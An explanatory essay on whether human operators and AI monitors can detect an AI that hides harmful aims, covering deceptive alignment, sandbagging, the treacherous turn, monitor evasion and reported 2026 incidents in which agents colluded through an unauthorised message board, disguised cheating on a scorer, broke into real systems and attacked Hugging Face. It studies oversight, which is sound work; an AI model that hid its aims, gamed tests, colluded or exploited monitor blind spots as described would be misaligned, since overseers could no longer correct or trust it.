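# Can human operators catch a malicious AI that hides what it does, and when does that stop being possible?

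## What the question asks

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Its *operators* are the people or organisation that run it and can restrict it or shut it down. AI safety researchers ask whether operators can discover in time that an agent is secretly pursuing aims they would reject, and whether agents can become too capable for operators to do so.

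Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom gave early versions of the argument that people cannot reliably control a system that reasons much better than they do. The usual reply is that people have other advantages, since they own the computers, keep the records, and can read part of what goes on inside the system. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from words like "hide", "capable" and "threshold", which each have several different meanings.

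A *malicious AI* is an AI that pursues aims its operators would reject and chooses its actions partly to keep them from finding out. The term implies nothing about feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that badly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation can produce dangerous behaviour without any hostility. An agent that deletes a database by mistake or breaks a rule in plain view is not malicious in this sense, because it is not acting to avoid discovery. *Concealment* means keeping the overseer from recognising harmful activity, aims or abilities. The *overseer* checks the AI's activity and may be a person, a team, another AI or a mixture. A *monitor* is a person or program that reviews an AI's actions or reasoning while it works.

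Three research programmes bear on the problem. *Alignment* is the attempt to make an AI's aims match what its developers or users intend. *AI control* is the attempt to keep an AI from causing disaster even if alignment has failed and the AI is working against its operators, though its proponents do not expect it to work at every level of capability. *Scalable oversight* is a family of methods meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) give plain "oversight" a more modest meaning in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a research organisation within the British government). There it means the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties, whether by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident afterwards.

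### A coding agent with something to hide

Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes and runs code. The agent takes 100,000 actions a week, such as opening files, editing them, running tests and installing packages. In one of these actions, it makes a harmful change and hides it. Spending thirty seconds reviewing each action would take about 833 hours for the week, so the company would need 21 full-time reviewers to watch one agent.

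The harmful change is an *action* at a specific point in the record. The overseer's difficulty is finding it among the 99,999 others and recognizing that it is harmful.

The *aim* behind the change is harder to find, because no line in the log records it. An agent may hold such an aim for months and, in nearly everything it does, behave exactly like an agent that does not. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned when it behaves as intended during training because this protects a different aim from correction. Before release, developers look for hidden aims with "honeypots", staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots means much.

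An agent may also hide an *ability*. If the coding agent can break into servers but deliberately fails the test for this, the company may give it access it would otherwise have withheld. This deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier UK AISI report, models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but the institute had no evidence that they tried to do so unprompted.

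Operators can find one of these without finding the others. A reviewer who spots the harmful change but takes it for an honest bug will fix the code and leave the agent in place with the same aim. A reviewer may also have good evidence that the agent's aim is malicious but not know which of last month's 400,000 actions to undo.

### Predicting, recognising and observing

The company has three ways of catching its agent, and they make very different demands on the overseer.

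The overseer can try to *predict* which part of the code the agent would attack and how it would disguise the attack. Superior reasoning does give the agent an advantage here. An agent that considers more options than the overseer, or thinks further ahead, may choose an attack the overseer never thought of, and a defence designed only for foreseen attacks would not stop it.

The overseer can *recognise* the harm when it appears, by judging the change after the agent has written it. The overseer does not need to have foreseen the change or be able to invent it, just as someone who could never plan a fraud may still notice that the accounts do not add up. How well this works depends on the kind of harm. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues say that watching actions alone gives a baseline of oversight for tasks in which harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Code that sends customer records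 to an unknown address is one example. But a small flaw can look like an ordinary programming slip, and to judge it the overseer may have to understand the code almost as well as the agent does. Recognition therefore takes skill at judging one finished piece of work, which is narrower than the skill needed to out-think its author.

If a monitor checks about 100,000 harmless actions a week and raises a false alarm on only one in a thousand, it flags about 100 of them. If it also flags the one malicious action, a human reviewer has to pick that action out of about 101.

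Finally, the company can *observe* the reasoning or internal activity that leads to the action. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a text in which they reason before they act or answer. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose reading this text for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warn that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. An overseer who reads "the reviewer will not check this file" in a chain of thought learns something important without having to work it out. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors which read the chain of thought outperform monitors which see only actions. The company can also use a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and estimates whether some property, such as deception, is present.

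Observation works only if the AI's incriminating thoughts are there to read, in a form the overseer can understand. That depends on how developers build and train models, and UK AISI's tests suggest that several of the properties that help overseers are weakening.

Only predicting an AI's moves requires the overseer to out-reason it, so a weaker mind may still be able to catch a stronger one whose moves it cannot foresee. But if the coding agent's change takes effect immediately and does permanent damage, recognising it an hour later is too late. To prevent such damage, the company must either hold every risky action until something has checked it or have guessed in advance which actions to forbid. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies have monitors review transcripts of their internal agents' actions and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers.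 This monitoring is "offline" because the review comes after the action, so it can identify the agent responsible but cannot by itself prevent the first harmful action.

### Agents and monitors at the end of 2026

Coding agents are now ordinary products. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, work with other agents and speed up AI research itself, some of them in settings such as critical infrastructure and financial services. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This finding means the malicious agent is no longer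 purely hypothetical, although starting a rogue deployment is easier than keeping it going once people look for it.

Other AIs now do most of the monitoring of AI agents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text of its reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that run in sequence before people get involved: activation probes, a model that acts as reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

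This changes what "human operators" can mean in the question. The person at the end of the chain sees only a handful of cases that machines have selected, and the coding agent has to get past the whole chain of oversight. If the monitor is as capable as the agent, the difference in reasoning ability mostly disappears, but the worry becomes whether the monitor itself can be trusted. monika_j and Hobbhahn accordingly list monitors' coverage, detection ability and trustworthiness as separate claims for outside evaluators to test.

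### More capable at what?

The *capability gap* is how far the AI exceeds its overseer in the abilities that determine whether it gets caught. The term misleadingly suggests a single scale of ability on which the AI ranks higher.

The coding agent needs several abilities to get away with its harmful change. It must be skilled enough to write the change, and it must be able to plan, since the change may have to survive weeks of edits by people who do not know it is there. It must understand roughly what the monitor sees and what a reviewer would find odd. It must also be able to tell a test from real work, or it may misbehave in a honeypot and never reach the company's code. This last ability is part of what researchers call *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and whether someone is testing it.

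These abilities need not rise together, and there is good evidence that capabilities in general do not. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, those in which a computer can check success, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)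 tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

Concealment probably falls on both sides of this divide. Training by trial and error works well on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that passes its tests. Predicting whether an unseen reviewer will find a change suspicious looks more like a matter of judgement, and an agent at work gets few tries at learning to do it. But a training process that rewarded a model whenever a monitor failed to object would make this task checkable too. UK AISI reports that frontier models already increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model could therefore become hard to audit while it was still mediocre at planning.

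The overseer's abilities are just as uneven. A monitor that writes worse code than the agent may still check all 100,000 actions equally closely, which no human team will do.

### A threshold for a given overseer

The *concealment threshold* is the level of AI capability, for a given overseer and setting, above which hidden harm is more likely to succeed than operators can accept. In symbols, let $P(c \mid o, s)$ be the probability that an AI of capability $c$ does serious harm before overseer $o$ recognises it in setting $s$, and let $r$ be the highest such probability that the operators will tolerate. If $P$ rises steadily with $c$, the threshold $c^*$ is the point where

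$$P(c^* \mid o, s) = r.$$

A change in the overseer, the setting or the tolerated risk moves $c^*$, even if the AI stays exactly the same.

METR has directly tested how the overseer affects detection. It gave agents a second task alongside one from an existing set, and had another model review their actions and flag any agent that was pursuing something extra. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February found that detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent was relative to the monitor. A company can therefore raise the threshold for its coding agent by using a better monitor, but if it upgrades only the agent, it moves closer to that threshold.

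The setting affects what the agent can access and when its actions are checked. An agent that can only propose changes, each of which must pass a check, has fewer ways to do harm than one whose code runs immediately on live systems. The answer also depends on how much risk the operator will tolerate. Suppose the monitor would miss one in fifty of the harmful changes the agent can make, so an attempt has a 2% chance of success. A firm whose agent edits help pages might accept that risk. For a bank that can accept at most a one in 10,000 chance, the same agent and monitor would carry 200 times the acceptable risk.

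Sienicki and Sienicki write the general idea as a difference, $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, between what AI systems can do at time $t$ and what people and institutions can do to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the gap supplies no universal safety threshold, since a widening gap may still be safe and a constant one may not be. An AI that doesn't surpass people at everything can still be hard to control if operators run it at large scale or connect it to important decisions.

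The single letter $c$ is a simplification for the same reason. Task skill, planning, knowledge of the overseer and the ability to recognize tests all vary separately, so the threshold is a boundary in a space of several dimensions. Two models with the same overall benchmark score can lie on opposite sides of it.

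## The argument that a weaker mind cannot catch a stronger one

Better monitors and tighter settings move the concealment threshold. Some writers believe that they can never remove it, and that an AI which reasons far better than its overseers will eventually get past any overseer. No single author gives the whole argument. Its parts come from about thirty years of essays and papers, and together they run roughly like this:

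1. An AI can come to think much faster or much better than the people who oversee it.
2. When two minds compete, the better reasoner will usually win, even though the other cannot tell in advance how.
3. An AI with aims its operators reject does best by behaving well until it is strong enough to stop.
4. Training cannot reliably remove this option, because ordinary problem-solving is enough to find it.
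5. An overseer cannot recognise harm that it could not have foreseen or does not understand.

If all five premises hold, then beyond some capability gap the overseer will miss the harm that matters, however carefully it looks.

### A fast prisoner with slow masters

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to their "masters" outside, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

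At that ratio, the prisoner does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. While a master spends one minute reading a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to work on the next one.

Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity", because the prisoner has an ordinary human mind that merely runs fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind of higher quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The distinction matters for detection because a slow reader, given enough time, can understand what a fast mind of the same quality has written. The overseer's main difficulty with such a mind is keeping up. A mind of higher quality may produce work that the overseer could never understand.

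The prisoner's escape in Vinge's story depends on its masters letting it think in private for years, keeping its memory intact and then acting on its advice. Operators who ran the AI for a second and then paused it for a month while they read the output would have reversed the speed advantage. More thinking time also cannot supply missing facts, such as the combination of a lock the prisoner knows nothing about.

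The advice is the most convincing part of the story. Walls give the masters little protection if they carry out instructions they do not understand. Even if they have not overlooked a tunnel or a broken window, they open the door themselves because of reasoning they cannot check.

Vinge also argued against building rules into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. This is a claim about what operators will choose, and it leaves open what they could achieve if they accepted a less able machine.

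### Knowing the winner but not the moves

A beginner at chess cannot predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used this example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) to argue that believing Kasparov is the better player means predicting the outcome of the game. He compared this to riding to the airport with a friend through a city he does not know, where he cannot predict a single turn but is confident that they will arrive. By the same reasoning, an overseer who cannot name any trick that a more capable AI would use should still expect one to work.

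Yudkowsky limited his example to play "within the confines of the chess board", where both players start with equal forces, take turns and see everything, so little besides skill can decide the game. Oversight lacks this balance because the operators control the AI's environment, write many of the rules and can stop the AI. Kasparov's wins in fair games do not show that he would beat an opponent with such advantages.

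One reader of the essay replied with the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will come on. The thermostat isn't intelligent, so reaching a predictable result by unpredictable steps isn't evidence of a superior mind. The example also shows that reaching a goal takes power as well as skill, because a heater that is too small for the house will leave the room cold however well the thermostat works.

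The same reader pointed out that people are confident in Kasparov because of his record of beating other masters. There is no comparable record of AI systems hiding serious harm from overseers who were looking for it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because harm that was completely hidden would not be on record.

In chess too, recognising a move is easier than predicting it, and any beginner can learn to recognise checkmate. Unlike a chess player, a malicious AI must make its winning moves look innocent to someone who examines them afterwards. But chess players sometimes understand a trap one move too late, and an overseer who recognises an attack only after it has done permanent damage is in the same position.

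### Behaving well until it no longer pays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *treacherous turn* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) uses it for an AI that at first cooperates and seems to share human values, then abruptly turns against its operators once it has enough power or autonomy. As in deceptive alignment, the AI hides its aims early on to avoid being corrected or shut down.

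This makes good behaviour poor evidence. Suppose a benign AI always has a clean record, and a malicious one gives itself away with probability $q$ on each of $n$ tasks. After $n$ clean tasks, an overseer should revise the odds that the AI is malicious as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, 3,000 clean tasks reduce the odds that the AI is malicious by a factor of about 20, but if $q$ is zero, no number of clean tasks changes those odds. The treacherous turn is in effect the claim that $q$ falls towards zero as the AI becomes more capable.

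Getting $q$ that low is hard. The AI has to keep its aim through further training, tell staged opportunities from real ones and judge correctly when it has become strong enough. The operators catch it if it moves too early, and may replace it with a newer model if it waits too long. Yampolskiy illustrates the danger with Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's comparison to Volkswagen's engines, which reduced emissions only under test. The deception worked for years, but it ended after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road, where the cheating software did not detect a test. This did not require the overseers of the laboratory test to become better engineers than Volkswagen's.

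Operators might also catch the AI before it has learned to hide. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Alexey Turchin, who argued that an AI cannot hide its thoughts until it decides to, so the decision itself could be visible. A related proposal is to store the AI's states so that operators can search them months later, with better tools, for the moment when it formed the intention. Both ideas assume that someone can read the relevant thoughts, and Turchin himself noted that most neural networks are opaque.

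Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that the decision to deceive may never appear in a recognisable form, a problem he called *deep deceptiveness*. In his story, developers have trained an AI so that any thought about deceiving its operators shuts down. The AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory and finds that long, unfamiliar instructions lead to long delays, because people are reviewing them. It cannot think about evading review, but it can treat a delay as an obstacle, and it has learned many general ways of dealing with obstacles. It translates the situation into an abstract network, with the operators as points and their carefulness as a set of numbers, and searches the network for a faster route. It finds a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests before the large one. The plan gets around the reviewers, but the AI's training would not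 have marked any of the steps that led to it as deceptive.

Soares called the story fanciful and its details unlikely. His general point is that "deceiving the operators would help" can be a true fact about the AI's situation, and good problem-solvers exploit facts. Training can suppress the obvious ways of exploiting this one, but suppressing every way would mean suppressing the general skills that make the AI useful. He did not think the problem impossible. Developers could try to make the fact false, so that deception would not serve the AI's goals, or they could learn enough about its thinking to notice when harmless steps begin to combine into a deceptive plan. Some of his readers thought an aversion to deception might hold if it were thorough enough, because the AI would also avoid looking for ways around it.

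The story supports the premise about training better than the conclusion about detection. It shows how an overseer could search the AI's reasoning for deceptive thoughts and find none. But the large request still arrives at the laboratory, and a reviewer who checks every long instruction with equal care, whatever the day of the week, will read it.

### When the overseer cannot understand the harm

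More recent versions of the argument address whether full authority would help the overseer. In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company, so that a three-month project begins and ends in less than two of the executive's days. He uses the analogy to show how three problems combine: the executive can take in only so much information, events move too fast, and the company's goals drift away from the executive's own. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, Aguirre concludes that increasingly autonomous AI will absorb power instead of granting it, as an ordinary tool would.

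This analogy is closer to an AI company's situation than Vinge's house is, since nobody has to escape. The executive remains formally in charge while others make the decisions. But even in ordinary companies, chief executives do not read every document. They rely on auditors and deputies who work at the company's pace, much as people at AI companies now rely on automated monitors. The analogy is strong evidence against oversight by a lone person, but much weaker evidence against oversight by a person with fast, honest deputies. The executive would still need to know that the deputies were honest. The executive could also insist on approving every major decision, but the company would then move at the executive's speed and a competitor that dropped the rule would overtake it, which is Vinge's point about competition.

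Speed is only part of the worry. In the *Executive summary* of his earlier essay, Keep the Future Human, Aguirre asks "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" Oversight is harder when the overseer cannot understand the AI as well as being unable to predict it.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores that case by making humans the superior minds. He assumes that ants have somehow succeeded in making humans serve them. In one scene, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside ant colonies and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

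In another scene, the ants guard against such surprises by allowing the humans to take only actions that ants can recognise. The humans may turn away an infected ant but may not develop a treatment for the fungus, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer's ants can therefore limit the humans to actions that ants understand, but they lose most of the help the humans could give.

Conitzer assumes that the humans are sincerely trying to do what the ants want, so his example is about the difficulty of giving instructions across a very large gap in intelligence. Ants that cannot recognise harm from helpers who hide nothing would presumably do worse against helpers who hid things. The ants still have some evidence of harm, because they can encounter anteaters and lose nestmates even if they cannot understand the farm. Similarly, an overseer who cannot follow how a harm came about may still notice its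 effects, if they appear gradually and in a place where somebody is looking. The programmer Hal Finney made a similar point in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), arguing that even ants can successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

People also differ from ants in ways that matter for detection. They keep records, build instruments and can ask other AIs for explanations, and they built the system in question. Conitzer acknowledges that ants could never have created their human helpers, but sets the point aside because he is asking only what success would look like. He also considers a smaller gap, in which AI understands each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still judge its decisions with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that the gap will stay so small, and cites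 people's continuing trouble understanding quantum physics intuitively as a sign that human understanding has limits.

Two short statements of this argument are widely repeated. In 2023, when OpenAI announced a research team on "superalignment", the alignment of AI much smarter than people, it stated that humans would not be able to reliably supervise such systems. It gave this as the reason for a programme to build AI systems that would help with the supervision, and did not report an experiment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has asked how many examples anyone knows of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, and suggested that a baby's control over its mother is almost the only case. Such cases are rare, but they are an odd comparison for AI, because no species has ever designed a more intelligent one, trained it, copied it for testing and kept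 the power to switch it off. Within human society, less expert people often oversee more expert ones, as when a board supervises engineers, though the gaps between them are far smaller than those Hinton has in mind.

### What the halting problem rules out

Many readers took a 2021 computer science paper to be a mathematical proof that would make the analogies unnecessary. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that nobody can write a program that decides correctly, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The Max Planck Society gave its press release a title that made a stronger claim, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

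The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong.

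Alfonseca and colleagues connect harm to halting in three steps. They suppose that there is a perfect harm-checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, which takes any program $R$ and input $D$ and correctly answers whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. Next they define a program called HaltHarm. It takes another program $T$ with an input $I$, runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, and when that has finished, carries out an action that harms people. If $T$ runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action. Therefore

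$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \quad \text{exactly when } T \text{ halts on } I.$$

A perfect harm-checker would thus solve the halting problem for any $T$ and $I$. Turing proved this is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but its scope is narrow. It shows that every checker fails on some program, but it does not show that any particular program defeats its checkers. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified much more complicated software, including an operating system. Even Roman Yampolskiy,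 who is convinced that advanced AI is uncontrollable, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection and added the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Its behaviour would then include every difficult case. CSER replied that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that no useful task requires one to. People can also simulate any program, given enough paper and time, and nobody concludes from this that their behaviour is unpredictable in principle. In an interview reported by Yuan (2021), Manuel Alfonseca also compared AI with people, asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. If it is not, the theorem puts AI in the same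 position as human employees.

The operators of the coding agent in the earlier example face a very different problem from the one in the theorem. They can stop a program after an hour, so they do not have to decide what it would do if it ran forever. They can easily determine whether it halts within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. They can also refuse whatever they are unsure about. A reviewer who found HaltHarm in a proposed change would see a line of code that harms people and reject the change without needing to know whether $T$ ever finishes. The proof applies only to a checker that must block every harmful program *and* allow every harmless one. It does not rule out a checker that may block some harmless programs, although an overcautious one could make the agent useless.

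Operators can also tolerate some error. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods may work, leaving at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their theorem rules out only an error rate of exactly zero, so it does not show that any AI is above the concealment threshold for an operator who accepts a risk $r$ greater than zero.

The paper compares containment to identifying "busy beavers", simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and at the time of the paper mathematicians had settled only the cases with fewer than five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case. People were able to solve this particular case without a general method, but it took decades, and a modern AI is far more complicated than a five-state machine.

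That practical difficulty is a better reason for concern than the theorem, and the arguments for it do not depend on the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification covers only highly restricted programs and inputs, while people want AI to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, problems that do not fit those restrictions. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

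### Yampolskiy's case for "unmonitorability"

Yampolskiy's 2024 paper makes the broader claim that monitoring advanced AI is impossible. He defines monitorability as the capacity to observe, understand and predict an AI's behaviour to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects and intervene *before* they occur. His formal version requires an accurate prediction of the possible advanced capabilities for any input the system could receive. A monitor that stops a harmful action when the agent proposes it may protect the operators very well, but it still fails this definition if it did not predict that the agent could produce that action.

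His evidence is persuasive for prediction in that strong sense. Developers find abilities in their models that they had not expected, and they cannot test for an ability nobody has thought of. A model may also acquire new skills after release. Some of his other arguments are less rigorous. He draws a parallel with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which does not apply to software, and he treats emergent properties as undetectable in advance "by definition", which assumes his conclusion in the definition. He is also inconsistent about how much he claims, since the section headed as a proof of impossibility begins by calling accurate prediction "likely to be impossible".

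The most rigorous result he cites is a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that someone who trains a machine-learning classifier can plant a *backdoor* in it, a secret way to change its answer by slightly altering the input. For some kinds of model, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor, even with full access to its code. An overseer therefore has good reason not to rely on inspecting a finished model that an untrusted party has trained. The proof does not show that an AI could plant such a backdoor in itself during ordinary training. It also applies only to inspection before use. Once somebody activates the backdoor, the classifier gives a wrong answer, and an overseer who has another way to check that answer can notice the error.

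Yampolskiy ends with the general principle behind his argument, that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but "the reverse is not true". He gives no proof, and his own list of what remains possible includes complete logs of an AI's thoughts and actions, AIs that monitor one another, and analysis of how long a system takes to think. He presents these as partial remedies and warns that a monitor clever enough to understand an advanced AI may itself become hard to control. But even partial remedies are incompatible with a flat rule that a weaker party cannot monitor a stronger one.

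### A gap with no figure attached

The argument is strongest when the overseer cannot understand the AI's work even with explanations, the operators act on that work anyway, and the harm becomes visible only after it is irreversible. Nothing in the replies to Vinge or Conitzer helps an overseer in that position, because they could not interpret better records and would not know there was a reason to switch the system off.

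This supports a limited claim about the concealment threshold. If the overseer $o$ stays fixed and the setting $s$ is open enough for the AI to do work the overseer cannot judge, then at some capability $c$ the chance of undetected harm will probably exceed any small risk $r$ that the operators would accept. Operators can postpone that point by improving the overseer. They may be able to avoid it by restricting the AI severely enough, as Conitzer's ants do, but they then lose much of the benefit they built it to provide.

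Vinge, Aguirre and Conitzer do not show how large the capability gap must be before overseers can no longer catch an AI. Vinge chose a factor of a million and Aguirre a factor of fifty, both for speed of thought, which is only one component of the gap. Conitzer chose the gap between an ant and a person, which has no unit of measurement. They picked these gaps to make the difficulty easy to imagine, and none derived a gap from observations of how often overseers catch the systems they oversee.

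## What overseers have besides reasoning ability

The operators of an AI have advantages that Yudkowsky's beginner lacks against Kasparov. They can remove most of the AI's options before it starts, rerun it in the same situation, and study a record of what it did for as long as they like. How far this makes up for weaker reasoning depends on a few numbers and on whether operators use these advantages, which they often didn't in 2026.

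### What the operators control

The operators decide where the AI runs, what it can reach and what its task is. If a coding agent has no network connection, it cannot send customer records to anyone, however well it reasons. This advantage depends less on understanding the AI than the operators' other advantages do, but it requires them to know what setting they have built. In 2026 Anthropic ran hacking exercises in which its Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models were told there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and that neither the company nor the partner that built the exercises knew. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

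Operators can also run the AI again. Because they hold both the model and the text it was working from, they can come close to recreating the original situation, changing one detail and seeing whether the model still misbehaves. This can't be done with a human suspect. In September Anthropic (2026) published a fuller assessment of the incidents and applied this method to the worst of them, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In its written reasoning, the model had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Investigators showed the results it had received during the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified them as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

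The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when they described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. In another experiment, they added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, and the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route. Anthropic warns that edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and it could not establish what the model "believed". The reruns still led Anthropic to revise its view. In July it had largely accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on those statements.

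Records are another advantage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI systems leave logs, chains of thought and internal activations, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. Operators can also watch an AI continuously, which human employees would not accept. They can re-examine a log a year later with a better monitor or a better question, but only if they kept the log and stored it where the AI could not rewrite it.

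Lastly, the operators may need to catch the AI only once. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so one clear case of sabotage is evidence about every copy in use.

### What the AI has

An AI can act faster than a person can review its actions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, or about one every twelve seconds. A person who spent thirty seconds on each action would need about 147 hours to review what the agents did in 60.

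A malicious AI can also act through many agents at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. It describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the automatic scorer worked. This weakens the operators' advantage of needing only one catch, because if nobody acts on the catch, the remaining agents may learn more from it than the overseer does.

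The AI can choose when to act, so the overseer has to be ready all the time. Suppose the coding company's monitor has a 10% chance of noticing a harmful change in half of the files and no chance in the other half. An agent that can't tell the two halves apart faces an average risk of 5% on each attempt. If it can tell them apart, it can avoid all risk from the same monitor by making harmful changes only in the second half.

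An AI may learn how overseers check it from past tests, because models learn from public text, which includes papers about how researchers evaluate them. The agents in the OpenAI incident had read the paper describing ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and concluded that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. They put days of work into making their cheating look legitimate, but Greenblatt reports that the scorer did not check for it in the way they feared. A published description of a test can therefore mislead an AI, although operators would be unwise to count on that.

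### Many attempts or one

If the overseer catches each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent of one another, its chance of catching at least one of $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A poor monitor, with $p = 0.05$, catches a single decisive act 5% of the time. If the AI has to make 60 attempts, the same monitor catches at least one of them about 95% of the time.

On average, the operators first catch the AI on its twentieth attempt, after missing nineteen. They lose little and learn a great deal if each attempt steals only a little computing time, but a 95% chance of eventually catching the AI is not much use if any one attempt could do permanent damage.

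Independence is a generous assumption as well. A monitor that cannot recognise some kind of flaw will fail to recognise it the sixtieth time too. Let $b$ be the probability that the overseer is blind to the whole class of act. The chance of at least one catch becomes

$$(1-b)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

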